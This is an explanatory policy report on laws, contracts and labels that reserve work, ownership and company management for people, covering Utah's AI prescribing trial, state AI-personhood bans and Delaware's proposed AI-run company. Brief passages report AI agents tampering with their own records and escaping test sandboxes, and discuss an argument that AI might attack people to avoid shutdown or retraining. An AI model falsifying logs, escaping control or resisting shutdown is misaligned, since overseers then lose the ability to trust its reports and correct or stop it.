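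A first phase of 100 patients can easily miss rare mistakes. An AI that made a disqualifying mistake with one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of getting through the phase without making one, and an AI that did so with one patient in 1,000 would have a 90% chance. A test this short may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be far too lenient for drugs that can kill.

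### Work that needs a person there throughout

A rule that a person must be present protects much more paid time than a rule that a person must approve AI's work, because approvers can spend less time by reviewing faster. The Illinois act, for example, bars AI from talking to clients as a therapist would, even if a licensed therapist supervises it, so an hour of therapy takes an hour of a therapist's time. AI can still book appointments, send bills and keep notes.

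But the act covers only therapy. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and its definition of therapeutic communication applies only in "a clinical or professional setting". It may therefore not cover someone who tells a general chatbot about a divorce. The act protects therapists from competing products marketed as AI therapists, but perhaps not from the free chatbots their clients already use.

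Vehicles are the other main example. When New York City gave the robotaxi company Waymo its first test permit in August 2025, it required a trained specialist behind the wheel. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, campaigned for the bills, but Governor Newsom vetoed both.

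A rule like this costs more than the operator's wages. A 1,000-mile trip at 55 miles an hour takes about 18 hours, so at $30 an hour the operator's pay adds about $545. US rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours before taking ten hours off. If the operator has to follow the same limits, the trip takes 28 hours, and the truck sits idle for ten of them.

The law also has to define "present". If someone in a remote office counts, one person, possibly in another country, could supervise ten trucks at once, and nine of the ten jobs would be lost.

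### Union contracts

Unions can get similar protection by contract, without a new law. About 24,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have a contract that runs until 30 September 2030. The previous contract, quoted in Fortune (2024), barred semi-automated equipment until the union and employers agreed on workforce protections and staffing levels. The *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) between the union and USMX, the port employers' group, keeps the earlier contract's terms except where it changes them. The Maritime Executive cites reports of a compromise that lets ports introduce new technology as long as it doesn't affect jobs.

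Suppose a terminal has ten cranes, each with its own operator, and could buy new ones that let one person run three. If it has to keep all ten operators, the new cranes save nothing on wages, so they are worth buying only if they move more containers, wear out more slowly or reduce accidents.

The dockworkers had a lot of bargaining power. They stopped container shipping for three days in October 2024, and the deal that followed also raised wages by 62% over six years, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The town's accountants couldn't win a deal like that by striking, because their customers would only move to the AI firm sooner.

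According to the employers' association PMA (2025), the contract at West Coast ports instead guarantees a weekly income to eligible registered dockworkers who can't get full-time work, including those who lose work to technology. This protects income without reserving the work, so it is closer to redistribution than to a firewall.

The contract that ended the Hollywood screenwriters' strike in 2023, and ran until May 2026, allowed studios to use AI but made replacing writers less profitable. A studio couldn't require a writer to use AI, and text from an AI didn't count as a writer's work. Suppose an original script paid $100,000 and a rewrite paid $40,000. A studio that hired a writer to fix an AI's first draft had to pay her $100,000, as if she had started from nothing.

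Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. A new studio without union writers could make a film entirely with AI and sell it to the same audience.

### What licensing does to pay and employment

The best evidence on what reserved work costs comes from licensing rules that predate AI. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, relied on differences in which jobs states license. Dental assistants, for example, need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Using a national survey that has asked about licences since 2015, they identified jobs where the share of licensed workers was unusually high for that occupation and that state, and compared their pay, hours and employment with those in other states. The comparison assumes that states didn't license an occupation because of something that was already affecting its pay or employment.

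They estimate that licensing an occupation raises hourly wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cuts employment by 29%. If a state has 100 opticians who earn $25 an hour and work 2,000 hours a year, licensing would leave 71 who earn $28.75 and work 2,060 hours. Each would make about $59,200 a year instead of $50,000, but total pay in the occupation would fall by 16%.

Licensing reduces the value that workers and customers get from the occupation by about 12%. Workers bear 70% of the loss, because the higher wages make up for only about 60% of what the required training costs them. Customers bear the rest, because the value they place on better-trained workers offsets only 80% of the price increase. Workers who already have the job often keep it without the new training that newcomers must pay for. They still get the higher wages, which partly explains why they tend to support licensing.

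The figures apply to jobs that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas say their main results are uninformative about doctors and lawyers, who need a licence everywhere. When they extend their analysis to such jobs, they estimate that licensing raises what customers are willing to pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile.

The estimates may not apply to a rule against AI, for three reasons. The first is that the price gap is much larger. A normal licence keeps out untrained people who charge somewhat less. If an accountant's fee rose in line with the 15% wage effect, licensing would account for about $260 of a $2,000 bill. Keeping out the $20 software would cost the customer $1,980, over seven times as much.

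The effect on employment could also reverse. In the study, licensing reduces employment because it keeps out people who would otherwise do the job. But if AI would otherwise replace all 100 accountants, a rule that keeps 71 of them in work increases human employment. Workers would then gain from the rule, and customers would bear nearly all of the cost.

The third difference is quality. Customers in the study paid higher prices but got better-trained workers. If software is as accurate as an accountant, paying more for the accountant gets customers nothing extra except perhaps someone to talk to, and people who can't afford the higher price go without. Access is already a concern in medicine. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an executive at the hospital group Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's care providers to have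 retired by 2035. Some patients may be unable to get a prescription except from an AI.

### Safety, accountability or income

Supporters of these rules usually say the aim is safety, while critics suspect it is to protect incomes. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's trial. They argued that every renewal needs a clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps renewing a drug may stay on an outdated treatment for years. They also wrote that "financial motivations" had overridden the duty to have medical professionals review the plan first. The state refused and said it had no stake in any company's success.

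The board asked for a pause and offered to help introduce AI safely, which fits a concern about safety, though doctors have money at stake too. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. Before its own trial began, Nolla met the board, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews.

The details of a rule are often better evidence of its purpose than what its supporters say. Utah's approval requirement shrinks if the AI performs well, as a safety rule should. The Illinois act gives AI no way to qualify, however good its results, so safety can't be its only effect. But it leaves clergy and volunteers free to offer support, an odd choice if the aim were simply to bring therapists more customers. California lets a union waive the firing law in a contract that protects workers from management by algorithm, which suggests the law is meant to protect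 workers rather than the public. The dockworkers' contract is openly meant to protect jobs.

The safety argument for having a person approve every result gets weaker as AI improves. Suppose the AI now misreads only ten of the 10,000 scans. A careful doctor catches eight of these errors, but if she also wrongly changes one in 200 correct readings, she adds about 50 new ones, and patients would be safer without her review. A safety operator can likewise introduce an error by grabbing the wheel of a truck that was about to brake correctly.

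There is some evidence that hospitals can reduce human checks without harming patients. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI decided which scans needed two radiologists and which needed only one. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the group screened with AI had 29% more cancers detected. A person still looked at every scan, so the trial doesn't show that hospitals could do without radiologists.

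Even an AI that does better than doctors on average could fail seriously in many clinics at once. If 1,000 doctors each make a different mistake, the harm is spread out and someone may notice each one, but if 1,000 clinics use the same AI, an update could give every patient on one drug the wrong dose on the same morning. Regular human checks of a random sample would still be worthwhile, even if checking every case wasn't.

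Accountability requires someone who can be sued or punished, but that person doesn't have to repeat the work. Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name even though no person writes them. Once the later phases begin, the clinician may see a prescription a week after the patient started using the cream, or never. Making her responsible for it gives the patient someone to blame but does little to prevent errors. Holding the company liable would make more sense, since it controls the software. Utah's agreements leave companies open to lawsuits, and the state can end a trial of the software.

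Other reasons for reserving work for people would apply even if AI did the work as well as people or better. A patient may want to know whether "Dr. Lee" is a person even if the software is the better doctor, so Delaware's rule on titles would still serve a purpose. A fired packer may want to explain about the broken scanner to someone who can change the decision. A town may still want people who can take over its accounts when the software fails.

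As AI improves, the argument from income gets stronger because more people stand to lose their jobs, but so does the objection to it, because customers give up a better and cheaper service. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the town's accountants, safety can no longer justify a rule that keeps it out. The town would have to decide openly whether keeping the accountants in work is worth $1,980 per business each year.

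## Barring AI from owning property and running companies

Laws that reserve jobs for people don't determine who owns the firms or collects the profits. A government could also reserve ownership for people by refusing to give AI systems legal capacity, which is the ability to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Adults and companies have this capacity. Brakel (2026) notes in *Should AIs be people too?* that the Dutch East India Company was among the first modern companies to get it.

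An AI system without legal capacity can't sign a lease or hold a bank account in its own name. It has to act through a company or a human principal, who is legally answerable for what it does. If an AI bookkeeper earns $10,000, the money belongs to its owner, who can also sell the software or switch it off. Denying AI legal capacity appeals to people worried about losing influence over the economy because profits and control go to a person, at least legally, however much work the software does.

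Running a business doesn't require legal capacity, though. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. A ban on AI ownership wouldn't change this, because Luna doesn't need to own the shop to run it.

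### Contracts that agents already make

US law has long let software make contracts for its users. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, two parties' programs can form a binding contract even if no person saw the terms. If a baker's software orders flour from a mill's software, the baker owes the mill for the flour.

She may also have to pay if the agent orders 2,000 kilograms by mistake. The act lets a person undo her own error if the seller's system gave her no chance to correct it, but it has no similar rule for her agent's errors.

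Businesses can't easily avoid liability by blaming their software either. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a man about a discount for bereaved travellers, and he took the airline to a Canadian tribunal. The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650.

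That works when the customer knows which company to sue. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach argues that existing law can't close the accountability gap by itself, because a court must be able to identify who is responsible, who authorised the agent and where the money to pay a claim will come from.

### Companies with no members

In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern described how an AI system might get most of the benefits of legal capacity without any change in the law. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, normally aren't liable for its debts.

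1. A person forms an LLC.
2. She signs an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. She gives the company some money, such as $50,000.
4. She resigns as its only member.

The AI still owns nothing, but it controls a company that owns $50,000, and nobody is left with the right to overrule the AI or take out the profits.

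Step 4 is the doubtful one, because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement could override this rule. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed his reading of the statutes, and courts don't appear to have settled the question. Two companies might avoid the problem by owning each other, since each would then have a member and the 90 days would never start.

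John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, made a similar claim about several states' laws in 2023, as he recalls in an article with Delaware's secretary of state (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). Government Technology reports that the secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC in Delaware because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Both claims could be true, since in Bayern's method a person starts the company and then leaves.

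An ordinary corporation would be harder to use than an LLC, which doesn't need directors. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person (a human being).

### State bans on AI personhood

Idaho enacted a ban on legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That article, published in June, lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also counts four such laws among the bills introduced in twelve states.

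Idaho and Utah bar government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person (SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). A Tennessee bill, which passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being," "life" and "natural person" (AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*).

Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. It would have denied personhood to AI, animals, objects and features of the environment but let existing companies keep it, according to BillTrack50. The bill's summary includes no rule about directorships or damages. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should "assist humans, not replace human responsibility" (Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026)). Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April,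 and the session ended without the bill becoming law. Maynard plans to bring back some of his AI proposals, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

Bills in Ohio and Missouri would go further by forbidding AI systems to own property or serve as a company's director, officer or manager. They would also make the owner or user responsible for harm an AI causes. Neither had become law by June 2026. Missouri's session had ended, so the bill's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Ohio's bill lapses at the end of December unless the legislature passes it first.

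The four laws in force change little for now, because no AI had legal personhood before they passed. They mainly stop a judge or an agency from granting it later. They don't prevent an AI from running an LLC, because the company has legal capacity and the AI doesn't need its own. Ohio's rule on managers would cover this case, but an owner could avoid it by keeping the title of manager and approving whatever the AI recommends.

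### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware may do the opposite and let AI agents manage companies openly. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. In June 2026, a state committee proposed a trial of a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company or AIC (Spotlight Delaware (2026)). The trial would run in a regulatory sandbox. The details below come from a draft dated 2 June (Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026)).

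An AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI agent would manage it, but the company would need exactly one member, who would receive the profits. Only the member could sue in the company's name or dissolve the company, which the member could do at any time. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to run the business until a new agent took over. An AIC with no member would have to close, which would rule out Bayern's method.

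One AIC can't be the member of another, but an AIC could apparently own an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC. If the second AIC owned an LLC that owned the first, the circle would contain no human owner. The officials who approve applications would probably refuse this, but the draft's definition of a member doesn't exclude it.

The draft in general allows the member to be a person or a company, as press accounts say, but only companies and other organisations formed in Delaware can join the trial. Customers must be organisations too, so the baker could hire an AIC if her bakery were an LLC, but not if she traded in her own name.

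The business can have any lawful purpose except banking. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) says the exception covers financial services, but the exception's wording is narrower. Delaware's corporation law treats banking as taking deposits or issuing notes that circulate as money, so an AIC might be able to lend money or trade shares if other laws allowed it.

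A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit, and six would have to agree. The secretary of state would chair it and choose two members. The governor would choose four. The other three would be the attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission. Since Delaware's governor also appoints the secretary of state, the governor or the governor's appointee would choose seven of the ten voting members. Four legislators would attend without voting. Rejected applicants couldn't appeal to a court, and the public couldn't demand to see the applications or reports that companies submit.

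The AI agent would have to keep a signed log of its every action, which the state could inspect. Krista Griffith, a legislator who helped develop the plan, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review these logs, although the June draft doesn't require it. A more basic problem, raised in the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), is that an AIC's agent might alter its own log, since AI agents have reportedly tampered with records in recent incidents. Comparing the log with records from the company's bank and customers would help, because the agent is less likely to control those.

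The secretary of state could suspend a company and order it dissolved immediately. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats a state's power to dissolve a company as an existing off-switch. But dissolving a company doesn't stop the software, and a copy could keep operating through another company the same day. Delaware's draft deals with this partly by requiring applicants to swear that they can shut the agent down.

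### Who pays for an AI company's mistakes

The draft requires an AIC to have a minimum amount of capital, set by the secretary of state. If the minimum were $100,000, the company would have to hold that much in cash or similar assets, and its total assets would have to exceed its debts by more than $100,000. The draft also requires "sufficient capital" for the company's business, which a court might interpret more strictly.

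An AIC with $150,000 and no debts prepares the accounts of the town's 500 businesses. It makes the same error in all of them, and each business has to pay a $1,000 fine. The businesses are owed $500,000, but the AIC can pay only $150,000. The member doesn't owe the other $350,000 if the company had enough capital when it made the mistakes. The shield has four main exceptions:

- The AIC didn't have enough capital at the time.
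- The member used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, which includes conduct the member should have known was illegal.
- The member let it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.
- The member is liable for the member's own conduct under some other law.

Another clause could make the shield much weaker. The member must add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. If a court read the clause literally, the member would have to add about $450,000 after the accounting error, enough to pay the businesses in full and restore the minimum. Supporters and critics both describe a stronger shield, so a court might read the duty more narrowly. The member could also be a company with little money, whose shareholders would normally not have to cover the shortfall.

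Victims who allege fraud usually have to show what someone knew or intended. The draft presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive from its training. If the agent is a model trained on much of the internet, the AIC could be presumed to know nearly everything. The draft also presumes that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Fasken is unsure how these presumptions would work in practice.

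An ordinary LLC already protects its owner from the company's debts. An AIC mainly adds protection against the argument that the company was merely the owner's agent or instrument. In exchange, the owner accepts a capital requirement, a log and a duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a test. An owner who wants to avoid scrutiny could instead let an AI run an ordinary LLC without telling anyone.

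### How long the trial would last

Press accounts give limits of 24, 30 and 36 months, and the draft bill contains all three. Each company would have 24 months to finish its test. The programme could start up to six months after the governor signed the bill and would run for 30 months. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

If the bill became law on 1 February 2027 and the trial began on 1 August, both the programme and the law would end on 1 February 2030. The committee's final report could come as late as August 2030. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise legislators "a full record" for deciding what to do next, but legislators might have to decide on an extension six months before seeing it. The committee may publish interim reports but doesn't have to.

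### Objections to the Delaware plan

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. He was concerned that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and investors from "responsibility for reckless harmful actions", and he asked for the state's documents on the plan by 9 November. Meyer replied that the election was five days away and that he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. Democrats then won the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer will no longer chair the committee from January. The new majority has also promised oversight of AI companies.

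Comer also questioned the state's relationship with Norm Ai, which leads the partnership working out how companies will take part. Delaware paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. A lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger drafted the bill. The firm says its lawyers have helped with the state's company laws for generations (WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*).

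Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, thinks that the liability shield would "encourage riskier models to be used" and that Delaware wants the fees. The state collects more than $2 billion a year from companies registered there, about a third of its revenue, according to Fasken. At the draft's annual tax of $1,000 per company, even 1,000 AICs would pay only $1 million a year during the trial. If the form became permanent and 100,000 companies adopted it, the state would collect $100 million a year.

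Legal scholars have other complaints about the plan. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called it "a solution in search of a problem", and Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overall strategy for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might do (WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*). Andrew Baker, at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" (TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*). Fasken reports a concern about deterrence. An AI agent can't go to prison, while a human manager who considers dumping waste has to think about prison, her career and her conscience as well as the fine.

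Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone and says the state wants to define "where exactly liability lands" when something goes wrong. She and Nay argue that AI-run business is coming anyway and will move offshore if no US state provides a home for it. After several AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, pointed out that those environments were technical sandboxes. He compared them to a firewall and Delaware's legal rules to a fire code, which nobody abolishes because a fire got through a wall. The distinction is fair, but the legal rules rely on technical controls, since the member has to be able to stop the agent.

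The draft hadn't reached the legislature by 19 November, and Griffith said the AI Commission still had questions about it. Lawmakers are due to return in January 2027 and could consider it then. It would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it imposes a tax. Congress could also intervene. Corporate governance expert Charles Elson thinks the secrecy around the plan strengthens the case for federal control of company law (Delaware Public Media's *Money and Politics in Delaware* (2026)).

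### Using one state's company in another

Company law can't reliably bar AI from running companies, partly because of the internal affairs doctrine. Under this rule, courts apply the law of the place where a company was formed to questions about how it is run, such as who may manage it and what its managers owe its owners. If Delaware created a permanent AIC and one opened an office in Idaho, an Idaho court would normally look to Delaware law to decide whether its AI agent was a valid manager. Idaho's ban on AI personhood wouldn't obviously change this.

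Idaho could still apply its own licensing laws, and usually its own rules on injuries that happen there. Its courts might also refuse to apply a foreign rule that strongly conflicted with the state's public policy. LLCs faced similar doubt after Wyoming created them in 1977. For years, owners couldn't be sure that courts in other states would respect their limited liability. The doubt faded once nearly every state had passed its own LLC law.

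During Delaware's trial, AICs would get limited access to the market in Delaware only, though the committee could make agreements with regulators elsewhere. A state that objected could refuse to register AICs. They would be easy to recognise because each must have "AIC" or the full phrase in its name, but an LLC that quietly follows an AI's decisions would be much harder to find.

The problem also crosses national borders, because a company formed in one country can sometimes do business in another. In the 1990s, a Danish couple formed a company in Britain, which required almost no minimum capital, to do business in Denmark, which required 200,000 kroner. Denmark refused to register the branch, but the European Court of Justice ruled in the couple's favour in 1999. Argentina's government has since proposed companies without shareholders that AI agents could own and run, although a human would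 still have to answer for the debts (The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026)).

### Whether property would make AI cooperate

Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that natural persons should keep control. One reason to agree is that AI systems' wealth could grow faster than people's. Suppose AI systems own 1% of a country's wealth and reinvest all their earnings, so their holdings grow by 10% a year, while people spend most of their income and their wealth grows by 3%. After about 70 years, the AI systems would own half of the country's wealth without breaking any law or taking anything from anyone.

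Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that denying AI these rights could be more dangerous than granting them. They expect human-level AI systems, at least by default, to have goals that people don't share. People would want to switch off or retrain such a system, so it would have a reason to attack first, and people who expected an attack would have a reason to act even sooner. Both sides would be better off if neither attacked, but neither could trust the other to hold back.

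Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. An AI that can sell its work and keep the money has something to lose if it attacks. Suppose an attack is worth 60 to it and peaceful trade is worth 10 a year, so that trade is worth more after seven years. If the law lets people take everything the AI earns, trade is worth nothing to it and attacking is the better option. *AI Rights for Human Safety* also presents these rights as the foundation for later regulation, since a court can't, for example, make an AI pay damages if it owns nothing.

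The argument assumes that AI systems care about their future income and expect people to keep their promises. It also depends on how much AI systems gain by trading with people. If they could do nearly everything more cheaply themselves, the gain might fall from 10 a year to 1, and an attack would be worth 60 years of trade. So the argument is most convincing while AI systems still need people. But they would still own any property they acquired during that time when they later had less reason to cooperate.

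Delaware's trial wouldn't test the idea, because an AIC's profits go to its member. The agent managing the company would have no more to lose than Luna does.

### One owner with a thousand companies

Suppose a foreign developer pays a retired accountant in the town $50 a year for each company he agrees to own, and he becomes the sole owner of 1,000. Copies of the same AI system run all of them. No AI owns anything, so the arrangement complies with all four state bans. If the accountant named himself manager of each company, it might comply with Ohio's proposed ban too. But even if he worked full time, he would have about two hours a year for each company. The developer could collect the profits as software fees.

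Long before AI, people took money to serve as directors of companies they knew little about. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a tiny island in the English Channel, did this for thousands of companies. An English court eventually disqualified one man who had been a director of more than 1,300. Courts can therefore punish nominal directors, but by then this man had already lent his name to all those companies.

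Splitting a business this way also reduces what its victims can recover. A single company with $10 million could pay a $1 million claim in full. If 1,000 companies each hold an equal share of that $10 million, a victim of one company can collect only $10,000. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He argues that capital rules applied to each AI entity separately become ineffective because such entities cost almost nothing to create.

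Raising the minimum to $1 million per company would cover the claim, but it would keep out most honest small firms. Zucca would instead combine the liability of all companies under common control, so the victim could claim against the whole $10 million. A court could do this easily if the accountant owned every company, but if the developer used 1,000 different owners, it would first have to establish who really controlled them.

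Combining liability doesn't help much when all the companies fail together. If a fault in the shared model caused each one to do $1 million of damage, victims would be owed $1 billion and could again recover only 1%. Zucca therefore wants developers to be liable for harm caused by defects in their models and to hold capital to pay for it. He calculates that developers would have too little reason to prevent the losses unless they bore nearly all of what the companies using the model can't pay. By comparison, firms that bundle loans and sell them to investors often have to keep only 5% of the risk.

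Ordinary capital rules may not give developers that reason either. Insurers in some countries must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If a shared failure has a one in 500 chance of happening each year, a developer under the same rule might need no extra capital for it, so making the failure less likely would not reduce the capital it has to hold.

Delaware's trial would make large-scale splitting difficult. The draft sets no limit on companies per owner, but 1,000 companies would need 1,000 approved applications and pay $1 million a year in tax. If a permanent version had no admission committee, little except the tax and the minimum capital would discourage splitting.

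A government could also limit how many companies one person may own or direct. India generally limits a person to 20 directorships. With a similar limit on owners, the developer would need 50 people instead of one, but at $50 per company it would pay the same total. Each owner would, however, have about 100 hours a year per company to notice a problem. Making the developer liable is more promising because it doesn't depend on who the owners are, but a local court may not be able to collect from a developer that keeps all its assets abroad.

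## Human-made labels and communities that choose to limit technology

Without a new law, the town's accountants could still advertise that a person prepares every set of accounts. Customers who care about this could pay them $2,000, and everyone else could buy the $20 version. This kind of separation doesn't force anyone to give up a cheaper service, but it works only if buyers can recognise human work and will pay more for it.

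### From a maker's promise to a label

The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, launched a label for books called Human Authored in January 2025. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* describes how an author gets it:

1. She proves her identity, either when she joins the Guild or through an outside company that checks her documents.
2. She registers the title, which is free for members and costs others $10.
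3. She signs a licence agreement in which she promises that people wrote the text, apart from a trifling amount.
4. She receives the mark and a registration number, which readers can look up in a public database.

The Guild relies on its agreement with authors rather than checking manuscripts, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. An author who lies breaks a contract and infringes a trademark, and may owe significant damages. The Guild also limits how many new titles an author can register in a year, which makes the label less useful to anyone producing AI books in bulk. More than 3,000 authors have certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub.

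Harris Tweed, a Scottish woollen cloth, has a much older label backed by inspections. Under a 1993 Act of Parliament, islanders must weave the cloth by hand at their homes in the Outer Hebrides, and a public authority inspects it before stamping it. An inspector can visit a weaver's shed and see whether the loom has a motor, but can't tell from a finished novel whether a human wrote it.

### What counts as human-made

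Even for Harris Tweed, only the weaving has to be done by hand, and mills spin the yarn. A label for human writing also has to specify which steps a person must do, since ordinary word processors now contain AI.

The Authors Guild's Human Authored label allows writers to use AI to correct spelling and grammar, suggest a title or make an index, but not to rewrite whole sentences. Suppose one novelist gets her plot and characters from a chatbot and writes every sentence herself, while another invents everything but lets AI polish 30 pages. The second book can't have the label, though many readers would probably consider it more human than the first. The Guild says the first book falls "outside of the spirit" of the scheme, although the formal definition covers only the text.

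Creators can use the Not By AI badge on websites, art and other work if they estimate that people made at least 90% of the content. Read literally, that threshold would allow 30 AI-written pages in a 300-page book. It is easier to meet than a stricter threshold, but it gives buyers less information.

A strict rule also gives people who used a little AI a reason to hide it. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people rated art lower even when told that AI had only assisted a human artist. A label such as "human-written, AI-edited" would be more informative, but few authors would want it if readers treated it as a warning.

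### Why a label needs checks

Suppose readers would pay $15 for a novel they were sure a person had written and $10 for an equally good one by AI. If a fifth of the novels labelled as human-written are fakes and readers know this, they will pay only $14 for a labelled novel. If human authors need $13 a copy to keep writing, the price will be too low for them once more than 40% of labelled novels are fakes. Some authors then give up, which raises the share of fakes further, until the label adds nothing to the price.

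People can't reliably tell for themselves whether a work is human-made. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. The median participant got 60% right, when guessing would give 50%. People were also 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the effect was similar for AI pictures. The participants were volunteers who found the test through a blog, so they may not be typical. But if buyers behave the same way, they will be least likely to suspect a picture falsely sold as human-made when it is one of their favourites.

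Only very large penalties can make up for weak checks. Suppose the label earns a cheat an extra $5 on each of 300 copies, or $1,500 in total. If the Guild catches one cheat in 50, the penalty must exceed $75,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average.

Random audits would improve the odds of catching false claims. An auditor could ask for early drafts and question the author about them. At $500 per audit, checking one title in 50 would add $10 to the average cost of a registration, which equals the full fee non-members pay now. That seems affordable, but AI can also produce convincing drafts, and an honest author may have thrown hers away.

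### What buyers pay for human work

People say they value human work more. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. Columbia Business School reports experiments in which participants rated identical art higher for skill and value when it was labeled human-made. But neither result shows what people do when they have to pay.

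In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story by the AI model GPT-4, telling some that AI had written it and others that a person had. Those who were told it was by AI rated it lower, but they were willing to give up about as much money and time to finish it as those who were told it was by a person. Afterwards, almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for an AI story than for the same story by a person (*Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*).

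In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market for simple computer games across three studies with 1,025 participants. Human designers made some of the games by telling an AI coding agent what to change in a basic game, and an AI system made others alone. Buyers said how much of their bonus, up to $1, they would pay to play a new game instead of the basic one it came from. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by amateurs. Professional creatives did somewhat better than amateurs but worse than the AI.

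Telling buyers who had designed each game hardly changed the AI's lead. Across the studies, the AI's games led by 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know the designer and by 6.0 cents when they did. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

The two leads are close, but the reported figures imply a margin of error of about 6 cents either way. The experiment therefore can't rule out a human premium of up to about 7 cents, nearly a fifth of what a human-designed game fetched. The experiment also compared AI alone with a person using AI, and buyers who don't care about that difference might still care whether a person made something without AI.

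The economist Alex Imas has found that a human maker matters more when an object is rare. His essay *What will be scarce?* describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy rather than one of many raised the value of human-made prints by 44%, but of AI-generated prints by only 21%. The essay doesn't give the number of bidders. It also doesn't report whether human-made and AI-generated prints were worth the same when there were many copies, so the percentages don't show how much more people would pay for human work.

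In earlier experiments, Imas and Madarász found that people pay more for something when others can't have it (*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, 2024). Participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much when they learned that a random group would be barred from buying the same product. A human-made label might therefore help a potter who makes 50 bowls a year more than a novelist who wants to sell 50,000 copies of the same book.

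### Work that people may want a person to do

Games and short stories may be poor guides to services such as nursing, where the customer spends time with the worker. The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every task better than people. One answer is comparative advantage, but he agrees that it doesn't guarantee a living wage. He also discusses people's preferences and moral beliefs.

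People may prefer a human because they find beauty in the fact that a person made something, admire achievement, or want empathy. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet chess is more popular than ever because spectators want to see what a person can do. A dying patient may want someone who feels her distress, and a machine that only recognises it can't offer that. People may also believe that a human should make some decisions, such as whether to send someone to prison.

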